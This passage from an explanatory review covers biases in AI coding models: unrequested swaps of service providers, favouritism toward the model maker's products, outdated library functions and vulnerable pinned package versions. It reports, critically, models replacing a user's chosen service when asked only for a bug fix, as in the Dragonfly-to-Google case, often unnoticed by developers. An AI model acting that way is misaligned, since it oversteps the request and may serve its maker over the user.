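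A high Gini index does not by itself show a bias, because human developers don't spread their choices evenly either. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the models' answers with market shares. In one 2024 report, Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure had 23%. Amazon's share of the generated code for cloud hosting was above 30%, but Azure's was only 2%. Market share is an imperfect measure of how often a provider appears in training data. If Azure's customers are mostly companies that keep their code private, little of that code would be in the training data.

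The models also replaced services that the user had already chosen. Zhang and colleagues gave them working or slightly broken code and asked for changes such as a bug fix, a translation into Java or extra tests. In 11,582 of 571,057 answers (2%), the models switched to another provider without being asked. When one of the researchers, in their own work, asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used the Dragonfly speech framework, it rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech service. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

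Favouritism only partly explains these replacements. Google was the most common new provider but accounted for just 14.9% of the switches. Many switches happened during translation into Java, when the models often chose Java software from Apache and Spring. In programs that draw charts, models sometimes replaced a paid service with a simpler Python library, which could save the user money. Still, a developer who asked for a bug fix has reason to object to a change of provider.

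Developers may not object when a model replaces a service, because they may not notice. In a study, 50 participants found answers with a replaced service acceptable in 87% of their votes. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the participants overlooked the change, although some may have seen it and not minded. When the researchers pointed out the replacement in the Dragonfly case, 66% called it unnecessary.

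On a test set built to include many prompts known to trigger replacements, the models switched providers in about 30% of answers. Specifically telling them to use the original service reduced this to 10%, while a general appeal to be fair and objective raised it to 44%.

### Models and their makers' products

Gemini prefers Google's services, but models from other companies also use them heavily, so a raw count cannot show whether models favour the companies that make them. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark that accounts for other models' use of the same services. It has 20 kinds of task, such as text translation or file storage, for which several companies sell comparable services.

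They tested ten models whose makers, or close partners of the makers, sell such services. Three models without these ties, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls. For each task, the score is the share of answers in which the model uses its maker's products minus the controls' share for the same products. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google products in 47.0% of its answers and the controls did so in 28.2%, a score of +18.8 percentage points. Because OpenAI partners with Microsoft, an OpenAI model counts as favouring its maker if it chooses either company's services.

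| Model | Products counted | Single answers | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft, OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft, OpenAI | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |
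| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |

Six of the ten models favoured their makers in single answers, and two significantly avoided them. Models from the same company could differ sharply. Nova Pro leaned towards Amazon, while Nova-2 Lite used Google in 44.7% of its answers and Amazon in 11.8%. This is evidence against a single company-wide policy that works on every model.

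In the agent runs, each model had to create a ten-file project, and all seven models tested this way favoured their makers. Catal and colleagues also found that early choices tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google accounted for 90% of the provider choices in four later files with unrelated jobs. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes cases where the model would have chosen Google anyway. Staying with one provider can also be good design, since the user then needs only one account.

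Reordering the options was also enough to shift these preferences in agent runs. When the prompt listed suitable services from several companies, models chose their maker's product in 67% of the files if it came first and in 30% if it came last. This 37-point difference is almost as large as the biggest effect in the table. In single answers, the order had no consistent effect across models.

### Incidental or commercial?

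A model's preference for its maker's cloud service could be implanted or incidental. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google, for example, may include good code examples for its own services in the training data. Its model would then use those services in its code more often. If Google only wanted the model to answer customers' questions correctly, the preference would be incidental even though Google chose the data deliberately.

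VIBench's controls can show that a model has an unusually strong preference for its maker's products, but not whether that preference is deliberate. Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent. The strength of a preference is not a reliable test of intent either. DeepSeek relies heavily on Google for speech recognition with no obvious commercial motive, and a weak preference could still be deliberate.

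A developer could learn more by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the company's own documentation and code. If the preference disappeared without that material, the material would explain how it arose. To learn what anyone intended, an investigator would still need the company's internal records, especially its instructions to the people who rate answers and its rules for automatic scoring.

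Outsiders have weaker tests, such as checking whether a model's preferences change soon after its maker signs or ends a partnership, or whether it keeps recommending its maker's product after a user says that a rival's is cheaper and already in place. A commercial cause would be more likely if the results matched the makers' interests across many models and products. The opposite scores of Google's and Amazon's own models do not fit that pattern well.

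### The case for popular defaults

If a prompt gives no reason to prefer one library, a popular one is often a good choice. Twist and colleagues point out that code using established, maintained libraries tends to run reliably, and that Python's simple syntax makes code easier to read. Popular libraries also have more documentation and more answered questions online, and a developer who takes over the project will probably know them already.

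Models probably also write better code with the libraries most common in their training data, since the Java experiment by Ciniselli and colleagues suggests that this is true of language versions. Polars may suit an expert better than pandas, but a model that makes more mistakes with Polars could still produce a better program with pandas.

Models' preferences largely harm people other than the user. Twist and colleagues warn that a new library may struggle to gain users if models never suggest it, even if it is faster or safer. Later models would then learn even less about it. Human experts also have favourites, but a single model's preferences affect a great many projects at once, so the range of software in use may shrink even if each user gets a reasonable program.

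Popularity is a much weaker reason for a choice when the prompt states a requirement. A request for low latency is a reason to choose a compiled language, and GPT-4o-mini ranked one first when asked. Popularity also does not justify importing NumPy to average a few numbers, since each extra dependency adds something to install and update. Replacing a service the user has already chosen is even harder to defend, because the prompt did not leave that choice open.

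## Tests of outdated and changed library functions

A model's choice of function is easier to test than its choice of library or language, because a library's release history shows whether a function exists in a given version, while developers can disagree about whether pandas or Polars is the better library. The deep-learning library PyTorch, for example, once had a function called `torch.gels` for least-squares problems. Its maintainers deprecated that name in favour of `torch.lstsq` in version 1.2 (August 2019), then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in version 1.9 (June 2021). The right function for new code is therefore `torch.lstsq` in version 1.5 and `torch.linalg.lstsq` in version 1.9.

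A model might write `torch.lstsq` for version 1.9 because it never learned the name `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Or it might know both names but not which releases they belong to. It might also know all of this and still write the old name because that name is more common in its training data. GPT-4o-mini similarly recommended C++ and then wrote Python.

Researchers can separate these cases by changing the prompt. If the model cannot name the function from a description of what it does, it probably hasn't learned the function. If it can name the function but gives the same answer for every version, it hasn't learned when the function changed. If it answers a direct question about version 1.9 correctly but writes the old name in ordinary code, it has learned about the change but doesn't apply it.

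### Deprecated functions in code completion

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, ran what they describe as the first study of deprecated functions in model-written code. They went through the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries (NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn, SciPy, seaborn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers) and collected 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement. One pair concerns SciPy's function for counting the ways to choose some items from a larger set:

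```python
# deprecated
from scipy.misc import comb
comb(5, 2)      # 10.0

# replacement
from scipy.special import comb
comb(5, 2)      # 10.0
```

Only the module name differs. SciPy's maintainers have since removed the function from `scipy.misc`, so the first import fails on a current version.

The researchers then searched public code for uses of either function in each pair. They found 9,022 pieces of code with a deprecated call and 19,103 with a replacement. They cut each piece off just before the call and had seven models write the next line. The models ranged from the small CodeGen-350M to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5.

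Only 9% to 23% of the answers used either function of the pair. The rest were not necessarily wrong, since there is often another way to continue a program. Among the answers that did use one of the two, the researchers calculated

deprecated usage rate = D / (D + R)

where D is the number of answers with the deprecated function and R the number with its replacement. Across all prompts, the rate was between 25% and 37%, depending on the model.

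The surrounding code mattered much more than the choice of model. The models wrote the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time when the prompt came from code that originally used it, and 9% to 18% of the time when the prompt came from code that used the replacement.

The overall rate therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind a researcher includes. GPT-3.5's rate was 37% with about twice as many up-to-date prompts as outdated ones, and would be about 49% with equal numbers. Neither figure estimates how often a working developer receives a deprecated call.

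A deprecated call in old code is not always a mistake. Most prompts did not state the library version, and if a project still uses an old release, the deprecated function may be the only one available. The 9% to 18% figure is better evidence of a bias towards old functions, because it comes from prompts whose code was taken from programs that had already moved to the replacement.

To find out why the surrounding code mattered so much, Wang, Huang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the six downloadable models gave to the deprecated name and its replacement. In all six, the deprecated name was more probable after outdated code, and the replacement was more probable after up-to-date code. On average, the two kinds of code shared only 27% of their variable and function names, so the models had plenty of clues about which call came next.

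Those clues are weaker when maintainers only move a function. PyTorch 1.9 moved many linear-algebra functions into `torch.linalg`, and the code around them stayed much the same. The deprecated usage rate was about 50% to 70% for PyTorch, compared with roughly 20% or less for NumPy and scikit-learn. Seaborn doesn't fit this explanation, since its old and new code had the least in common of all eight libraries, yet its rates ran from 20% to 60%. Seaborn and NumPy contributed only three pairs each, so a single function could have a large effect on their results.

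Larger models were no better at avoiding deprecated functions. The rate of deprecated use rose from 25% for the smallest CodeGen model to 34% for the largest. The largest model produced one of the two functions more often, but it also followed outdated code more closely.

The researchers tried two fixes. In ReplaceAPI, software replaces a deprecated name with its replacement as soon as the model writes it, and the model then completes the call, including its arguments. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls for each downloadable model. ReplaceAPI requires an up-to-date list of replacements and control over how the model produces tokens. Customers of a commercial model usually lack that control. In InsertPrompt, the model tries again with an added instruction to use the replacement. This needs no special access, but Wang, Huang and colleagues did not find it effective or accurate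 enough.

Later benchmarks state the library version in the task, so a deprecated function no longer counts as wrong for a project that needs it. VersiCode (Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores answers by matching text, while GitChameleon 2.0 (Misra and colleagues, 2025) runs the code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that state-of-the-art models succeeded on only 48% to 51% of GitChameleon 2.0's tasks.

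### The same functions across 29 releases

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) point out that hand-built benchmarks cover at most a few hundred changes. They automated the work to build *LibEvoBench*, which has about 124,000 test items. It covers 29 of the versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy that projects pin most often, based on roughly 70,000 `requirements.txt` files from GitHub. Many projects pin versions that are several years old, so a useful model has to know old functions as well as new ones.

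The researchers used the official documentation and a scan of the installed package to find out which functions existed in each version and what arguments they took. They call a function stable if it has the same arguments in all the versions covered, and evolving if the maintainers added, removed or changed it between versions.

The benchmark has three tasks. In API Calling, the model fills in a missing call in code from a real project that pins the library version. In API Identification, it receives a module name and a description of a function, with the function's name removed, and must supply the name. In Signature Recall, it receives the function's name and the library version and must write the arguments.

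API Calling comes in four levels, each with different information in the prompt:

| Level | What the model receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Code with a missing call | Choice of function |
| L1 | The code and a description of the function | Choice of function |
| L2 | The code, the description and the library version | Choice of function |
| L3 | The function's name and the library version | Choice of arguments |

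Cipollone and colleagues tested thirteen models without extended reasoning. The newest was GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Every model's average score across the tasks was lower for evolving functions than for stable ones. Six of the thirteen models are listed here.

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
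| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |

The researchers also combine these results into a single score. For each task and library, they take the harmonic mean of the stable score S and the evolving score E, then subtract penalties:

score = average of [2SE / (S + E)] − 0.5 × SD(E) − 0.5 × A

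The average and the standard deviation (SD) are calculated across the library's versions, and A is the share of answers that would be correct only for another version. The final score is the mean over all tasks and libraries. The harmonic mean keeps a model from making up for a poor score on evolving functions with a good one on stable functions. GPT-5.4 came first with 86.0 and GPT-5.5 second with 85.1, mainly because GPT-5.5's results varied more between library versions.

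The gap in scores between stable and evolving functions was small for the oldest releases and grew towards the newest. On PyTorch, it widened from 7.5 to 24.8 points for GPT-5.1 and from 5.6 to 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores on stable functions hardly changed between releases.

Training cutoffs cannot fully explain the decline. Every release in the benchmark came out before the cutoffs of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these models' gaps still grew. For models with a cutoff in the middle of the range of releases, the score on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

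Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the decline depends on how much code for each release existed when a model was trained. This fits the frequency mechanism in the earlier worked example. Their conclusion is an inference, because they did not count the code for each release in any model's training data.

The comparison is also imperfect because stable functions have existed throughout the period, while many of the evolving functions in a recent release are new. New functions may be more specialised as well as less common in the training data. The set of evolving functions also changes from one release to the next. A cleaner test would follow only functions that exist in every release but whose arguments changed.

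The gap did not appear everywhere either. In API Calling with a description (L1), at least five models did better on NumPy's evolving functions than on its stable ones, some only slightly. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 72.3% on the evolving functions and 65.9% on the stable ones. The largest gaps were in PyTorch, where GPT-5.1 identified 83.6% of the stable functions from their descriptions and 54.8% of the evolving ones.

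### Why the version number hardly helped

A description of the missing function raised scores in API Calling by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version number made almost no difference. Cipollone and colleagues therefore call current models "version-oblivious".

A simpler explanation for part of this result may be that the models gave few wrong answers that would have been right for a different version, which are the only errors a version number can correct. When the prompt included the version, only 0% to 2.5% of answers on evolving functions, depending on the model and library, used a function that was missing from that version but existed in another. Such errors were probably rare without the version too, because adding it hardly changed the scores.

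Most wrong answers named either another real function or a function that did not exist in any of the versions. The researchers describe the errors as mostly confusion between real functions, but in API Identification on PyTorch, GPT-5.1 named a nonexistent function in 34.2% of its answers on evolving functions and the wrong real function in 10.0%. This looks more like a gap in its knowledge than a preference for old functions.

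Arguments gave clearer evidence that models mix up versions. In Signature Recall on PyTorch functions whose arguments had changed, 12.2% of the arguments that GPT-5.1 listed belonged to another version of the function, and 26.3% belonged to no version. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.3% and 6.5%. When the models wrote calls in L3, at most 2.6% of their arguments came from another version. In ordinary code, a model can leave out an optional argument it might get wrong, but Signature Recall requires every argument.

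Letting models reason before answering raised their scores but did not remove the pattern. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap on PyTorch still grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points. The version number helped slightly more, adding 1.7 to 2.8 points on evolving functions for the three models tested with reasoning.

The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks that stated the version, and the model never used it. However, they had instructed the model to output only the missing code, which may have made it less likely to search. Coding agents work under different conditions because they can inspect the installed package.

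The decline towards recent releases also appeared in a smaller test with Django, Transformers and aiohttp. That test covered three models and left out API Calling.

### Old knowledge against new documentation

If a model doesn't know about a change, the obvious remedy is to describe the change in the prompt. The new documentation then conflicts with what the model learned in training. Ashik and colleagues tested this with 270 changes from eight Python libraries: 45 deprecated or removed functions with a recommended alternative, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. SciPy accounted for 118 of the changes.

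All the changes came from library versions released after December 2023, a date the researchers chose because it was later than the training cutoffs of most widely used models. They tested eleven models from four families: DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen and GPT-4o-mini. Some of the changes may not have been new to the DeepSeek-R1-Qwen models, which came out in January 2025.

Each model had to write a short example that used the changed function correctly. In one condition, the prompt contained only a description of the change, such as a note that `scipy.histogram` was removed and developers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. In the other, the prompt also contained the function's full documentation.

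The researchers first checked whether the code adopted the change, even with errors, and then whether the code that adopted it ran. Models given only the description adopted the change in an average of 74.64% of answers, and 42.55% of those answers ran. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 32% of all answers that both adopted the change and ran. With the full documentation, the share of answers adopting the change that also ran rose to 66.36%, though some models stayed below 50%.

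Only 16.4% of the answers that failed to adopt a change used the old function. Another 42.1% left the required function out, and others contained invented functions. With only the description, about a quarter of all answers did not adopt the change. If the 16.4% rate holds there, about 4% of all answers used the old function. The share should be smaller with the full documentation, because more answers adopted the change.

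Incorrect use of the new function was a bigger problem. Among the answers that adopted the change but did not run, 26.6% failed because of incorrect parameters and 16% because the model assumed behaviour that the function doesn't have. Such errors can occur without any conflict with older knowledge. The 97 new functions, for instance, had no earlier version for the model to remember, although it could still confuse them with similar functions.

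Two changes to the prompt together raised the share of code that ran by about 11%. In one, the model reasoned about the documentation before writing code. In the other, which contributed more, it checked its finished code against a list of problems, such as a remaining deprecated function or invented arguments, and rewrote the code if necessary. Larger models adopted the library changes more often, but their code was not consistently more likely to run.

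### Teaching a model new functions

Developers could also retrain a model on new functions, so that nobody has to supply the documentation each time. In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches on functions that 21 Python libraries had added or changed after November 2023. They used GPT-5-mini to write programming tasks for these functions and kept only the tasks that the tested model failed three times without help and that GPT-5-mini could solve with full documentation.

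For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this left 1,670 tasks and 856 functions. An answer passed only if it called the intended function the same way as the reference solution, so an answer that solved the task with another function failed. Some of the failures when the model was not given documentation may therefore reflect a preference for an older method rather than missing knowledge.

The researchers then supplied different parts of the documentation:

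| Information supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Function name | 20.4% |
| Name and arguments | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Name, arguments and usage examples | 69.5% |
| Full documentation | 71.4% |

The model solved a fifth of the tasks when given only the function's name, so in those cases it had either learned how to call the function or could infer it. With only a prose explanation of how the function behaves, it solved just 3.2% of the tasks and rarely found the right function.

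Examples worked best overall, partly because GPT-5-mini had used the same examples to write the tasks. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with new examples on a slightly smaller set of tasks, the share solved fell from 67.8% to 61.0%. That was still well above the share solved with the function's name and arguments.

The list of arguments helped more with changed functions than with new ones. Adding it to the original examples raised the result from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed functions and from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. This may be because an example does not always use the argument that changed.

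In practice, software often has to find the right documentation first. When the researchers replaced the correct pages with the results of a search system, the model's score with full documentation fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. On 960 tasks where the search found the right function under every condition compared, the model still scored 6.4 points lower than when it was given only the complete documentation for that function. The search sometimes returned only part of a page, and it also returned text about other functions.

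In the retraining experiment, the researchers trained the model on tasks for 722 functions and tested it on 348 tasks for 178 others. They tried two forms of fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trained on tasks and their solutions. In RAFT, the training prompts also included documentation for two unrelated functions and usually for the right one, so the model practised picking out the relevant text.

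They also tried three kinds of model editing, which is meant to insert particular facts while changing little else in the model. MEMIT calculates a direct change to selected weights. GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and stores corrections in a separate table, applying them when a prompt resembles a stored one. AlphaEdit-LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and restricts them to changes that should barely affect the model's existing knowledge.

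| Method | Solved without documentation | Solved with full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| SFT | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |
| GRACE | 0.3% | 70.1% |
| MEMIT | 1.7% | 72.1% |
| AlphaEdit-LoRA | 1.1% | 75.6% |

Without documentation, no method scored above 2.3% on functions outside the training set, unsurprisingly, since learning one function doesn't reveal the name of another. With documentation, both forms of fine-tuning helped considerably, and the ability to use documentation transferred to these functions. None of the editing methods produced a statistically significant gain.

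Part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning the benchmark's rules. The benchmark counts it as a failure when a model writes its own version of the required function, even if the code works. The original model did this in 6.9% of the tasks with documentation, and after either form of fine-tuning the rate fell to 0.3%. But RAFT also corrected 24 of the original model's 37 failures in the surrounding program logic, so the model learned more than this rule. The RAFT model solved 69 of the 100 tasks that the original model had failed, and failed 20 that the original model had solved.

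The test also disadvantages model editing, which is meant to add specific facts rather than a general skill. A fairer test of whether training can store new functions uses the same functions in training and testing. In that test, training on the tested functions scored 17.6 points higher than training on other functions when no documentation was provided. This agrees with the earlier Java experiment. Training can therefore store new functions in a model's weights, but developers would have to repeat it as libraries change.

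Liu and colleagues suggest that developers train models to use documentation well, then supply details that change often, such as arguments and import paths, when the model writes code. The retraining experiment supports this, but it tested only one fairly small model, with a single training run per method. Larger models or longer training could give different results.

### Missing knowledge or a preference for the old form

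For the models in LibEvoBench, lack of knowledge explains more of the measured errors than a preference for old functions. The models often failed to identify a recent function even when given a description and the version number, and a model that has never learned a new function cannot be choosing an old one over it. An incidental bias can still be the underlying cause, since a function that is rare in the training data is harder to learn.

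LibEvoBench's scoring may hide some preferences for deprecated functions. If a deprecated function is still in the official documentation, the benchmark counts it as an existing function that was the wrong answer, the same category as an unrelated function that the model picked by mistake. To distinguish a preference from a mistake, researchers could ask a model which function replaced `torch.lstsq` in version 1.9, then give it an ordinary programming task for that version and see which function it writes. They would need to test many functions, and to keep the question and the task in separate conversations so that the question doesn't influence the code.

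These tests also miss functions whose behaviour changes while their arguments stay the same. LibEvoBench classifies such functions as stable, and NovelAPIBench selects only functions that are new or have changed arguments. Code written for the old behaviour would still run but could return a different result.

The choice of libraries also limits the conclusions. All four studies use Python, and most of their material comes from popular scientific and machine-learning packages. In NovelAPIBench, two machine-learning libraries, diffusers and transformers, account for 646 of the 1,670 tasks for the main model. Models might do much worse on a small, poorly documented library. Results for JavaScript packages could be better or worse, and the Java experiment tested versions of the language rather than of its libraries.

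A model that does well on these tests may still choose versions badly, because the project or the researcher has already fixed the version in each test. A model could use every function in PyTorch 1.9 correctly and still write `torch==1.5.0` in a new project's manifest.

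## Version numbers with known vulnerabilities

The tests of library functions set the version in advance. To find out which versions models name on their own, Wang and colleagues built PinTrace, a set of 1,000 programming questions from the forum Stack Overflow, and gave it to ten models released between April 2025 and March 2026. They checked the version numbers in the answers against PyPI and OSV's vulnerability database.

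### How PinTrace works

The questions date from 2020 to 2025, with more than half from 2020 and 2021. Each has an accepted answer with Python code that imports a third-party library. About 400,000 questions met these conditions, and a random sample would have been mostly about pandas and NumPy. Wang and colleagues therefore spread their selection over 267 libraries, although pandas still appears in 142 tasks, NumPy in 123 and the web framework Django in 88.

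The study included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, since no other library could produce a positive result. This suits a test of vulnerable versions, but it means the results do not estimate how often an ordinary request for code leads to a vulnerable version.

Each model answered every question once in each of two formats. The comment format called for a version number beside each import, as in the `cryptography==41.0.3` example. The manifest format called for the code and a `requirements.txt` file with a version or version range for each dependency.

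Models often omitted the requested version numbers in the manifest format. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of its library uses in the comment format but for only 6% in the manifest format, where it mostly wrote bare library names. Nine of the ten models gave fewer versions in the manifest. Only Qwen3-30B gave more, with 27% in comments and 59% in the manifest.

### What the rates count

Wang and colleagues calculate most of their rates per library use, meaning each time an answer uses a third-party library, and one per task.

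| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Specification rate | Uses with a version number | All library uses |
| Validity rate | Uses whose version exists on PyPI | All library uses |
| Library vulnerability rate | Uses whose version has at least one CVE | Uses whose version exists |
| High-risk rate | Vulnerable versions rated Critical or High | All vulnerable versions |
| Task exposure | Tasks with at least one vulnerable version | All tasks |

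Suppose a model's answer uses three libraries, one of them in a vulnerable version. The library vulnerability rate for that answer is one in three, but the whole task counts as exposed. A model that uses more libraries per answer therefore tends to have higher task exposure, even if it is no more likely to choose a vulnerable version of any given library.

The published library vulnerability rates do not match these definitions. In the manifest format, GPT-5.4 had 427 vulnerable versions among about 2,700 valid ones, which is 16%, but the reported rate is 22%. Task exposure is easier to interpret because the denominator is always 1,000.

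### The versions in the comments

In the comment format, task exposure ranged from 36.7% for Qwen3-30B to 55.7% for Kimi-K2.5. The models also tended to use the same few releases. For `requests`, a library for sending web requests, 75% of version comments named 2.31.0, although PyPI has more than 50 releases. For NumPy, 43% named 1.24.3. A flaw in one of these releases would affect a large share of the code that models write with that library.

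Kimi-K2.5 had the shortest median version lag (9 months) and Qwen3.5-397B the longest (31 months). Both figures are doubtful because the researchers got these models' training cutoffs by prompting the models for them. Qwen3.5-397B's answer was January 2026, only a month before its release. The median lag was about 16 months for GPT-5.4, whose developer publishes a cutoff.

The release dates are more reliable. Half of the versions that Kimi-K2.5 named were released by the end of July 2023, and half of those that Qwen3.5-397B named were released by the end of June 2023. The two models' supposed cutoffs are 21 months apart, yet the versions they named are almost the same age, which fits the frequency mechanism.

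Most of the vulnerabilities were already public when the training data ended. For each model, Wang and colleagues listed the distinct CVEs affecting the software versions it specified and found that 72% to 91% had been published before the model's cutoff. The highest figure is again for Qwen3.5-397B and depends on that model's doubtful cutoff date. The lowest is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025. Even at 72%, the lack of training data about later vulnerabilities cannot be the main reason the models chose vulnerable versions.

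The severity results need more caution because they compare versions with single vulnerabilities, and an old version often has several. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions were rated Critical or High, compared with 29% of all PyPI vulnerabilities in OSV's database. Wang and colleagues conclude that models favour versions with unusually severe flaws. But if a version takes the rating of its worst flaw, and each flaw has a 29% chance of being Critical or High, a version with four flaws has a 75% chance of that rating (1 − 0.71⁴). Models could therefore reach the reported figures just by choosing versions with several ordinary flaws.

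### Versions that the models never named

When an answer gave no version for a library, Wang and colleagues substituted the latest release on PyPI as of February 2026 and counted that release's CVEs too. This reasonably estimates what a user would have installed that month, but it doesn't show which version the model prefers. The paper nevertheless describes the results as vulnerabilities in versions that the models specified.

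Substitutes make up most of the vulnerable versions counted in some of the manifest results. GPT-5.4 used libraries 2,728 times in that format and named a version for 6.45% of them, or about 176. Yet 427 vulnerable versions were counted for it, so at least 251 of them must be substitutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro named about 228 versions, and 495 vulnerable ones were counted for it. The task exposure reported for the manifest format, 22% to 44%, therefore does not measure the models' choices.

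The most common vulnerable version in the comment format, `django==6.0.1`, also seems to come from the substitution. Wang and colleagues report that all ten models specified it, 400 times in total, but Django's 6.0 series began in December 2025, after the cutoffs of nine of the models. The study's own results on release dates also contradict the claim. GPT-5.4 named no version released after its cutoff of August 2025, and the most widespread version released after a model's cutoff was NumPy 2.2.5, which only six models named. In the comments for Django, the most common version was 4.2.0, at 43%. Flask 3.1.2, which ranks high on the list of vulnerable versions alongside the much older Flask 2.3.3, may be another substitute.

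The published totals are enough to calculate the minimum exposure that comes from the models themselves. In the comment format, GPT-5.4 left out the version for about 115 of its 2,387 library uses. Even if all 115 substitutes were vulnerable and each was the only vulnerable version in its task, they would explain only 115 of the 462 exposed tasks. At least about 347 tasks must therefore contain a vulnerable version that GPT-5.4 wrote itself. The same calculation gives a useful minimum for four other models.

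| Model | Library uses with a version | Reported task exposure | Minimum from the model's own versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94% | 50.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 50.7% | 31.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 52.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 50.5% | 17.7% |

For the remaining five models, the minimum is zero, because they left out so many versions that substitutes could in theory account for all the vulnerable ones, though this is very unlikely. In GPT-5.4's manifests, at most 427 of about 2,552 substitutes were vulnerable, or 17%. At that rate, substitutes would account for only about 200 of the 954 vulnerable versions that the researchers counted for Llama 4 Scout in the comment format.

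The main finding therefore holds: models often write vulnerable version numbers when a prompt makes them include versions. The lags also hold, because including substitutes in that analysis would have given GPT-5.4 many versions released after its cutoff. The preference for `requests` 2.31.0 cannot be an artefact either, because that version came out in 2023 and was no longer the latest in February 2026.

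The ranking of the models is unreliable. Qwen3-30B has the lowest exposure in the comment format, but it named a version for only 27% of its library uses, so its low exposure is weak evidence that it chooses versions well. The differences between models could also partly be due to chance, because each model answered each prompt only once.

### Invented version numbers

In the comment format, 2,998 library uses had a version number that matched no valid release on PyPI. Wang and colleagues report this as 11% of all library uses, but about a quarter of all uses had no version number. The invalid ones make up about 15% of the roughly 20,000 version numbers that the models did write.

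Of these cases, 2,757 were plausible version numbers that the maintainers had never released, such as the shortened `opencv-python==4.8.0`. In the other 241, the lookup failed because of the package's name. For example, Python code imports the biology library Biopython as `Bio`, but a search for a package called `bio` does not find it. The researchers' own software caused some of these failures because it used an incomplete list to translate import names into package names.

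An invented version number is usually less dangerous than a vulnerable one, because the installation stops with an error and the developer has to correct it. However, the correction takes time, and a coding agent may respond to the error by trying another number from memory.

### Old versions on a newer Python

Many of the named versions existed but could not be installed together. Wang and colleagues tried to install each answer's libraries under Python 3.12 and then ran a type checker, which checks for calls that do not match the installed library. Between 20% and 63% of the answers in the comment format passed both steps. Installation errors were the most common cause of failure for every model, affecting 124 tasks for GPT-5.4 and 472 for Qwen3-235B.

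The most frequent installation problem was a conflict between dependencies, which occurred in 84 to 249 tasks per model. Two pinned libraries may need incompatible versions of a third package, even though each pin works by itself. If a model recalls each version number separately, the versions may not work together. Another 8 to 134 tasks per model failed because an old release needed `distutils`, a module that Python 3.12 removed.

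To see how much the Python version mattered, the researchers repeated the test on four versions of Python, using tasks from BigCodeBench. In the comment format, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers passed on Python 3.10, but with the same code and library versions, 34% passed on 3.12 and 14% on 3.14. GPT-5.4's pass rate was 75% on Python 3.10 and 79% on 3.12, but fell to 28% on 3.14.

The manifest results ran in the opposite direction, with only 3% of GPT-5.4's answers passing on Python 3.8, compared with 92% on 3.12. The failures on 3.8 are probably another effect of Wang and colleagues' substitution. They assigned each library its newest release, which often no longer supports Python 3.8. They treat the failures as a risk of leaving out version numbers, but a package manager given a bare name would have chosen a release that works with the installed Python, so real users would have had far fewer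 failures.

BigCodeBench also comes with tests that run the code. In the comment format, nine models passed fewer than 20% of 724 tasks, mostly because the program stopped before any test could start. GPT-5.4 passed 49%. Old versions caused some of the failures, but so did invalid syntax, which MiniMax-M2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often produced in this format (in 337 and 126 of the PinTrace tasks, respectively).

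In a further experiment, the researchers took answers that had failed to install and whose named versions had no CVEs. They replaced the failing versions with ones up to three releases earlier or later and left the code unchanged. Depending on the model, this made 17% to 55% of the answers installable. The rest may need a more distant version, or may combine libraries that do not work together at all.

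### Asking for safe versions and supplying them

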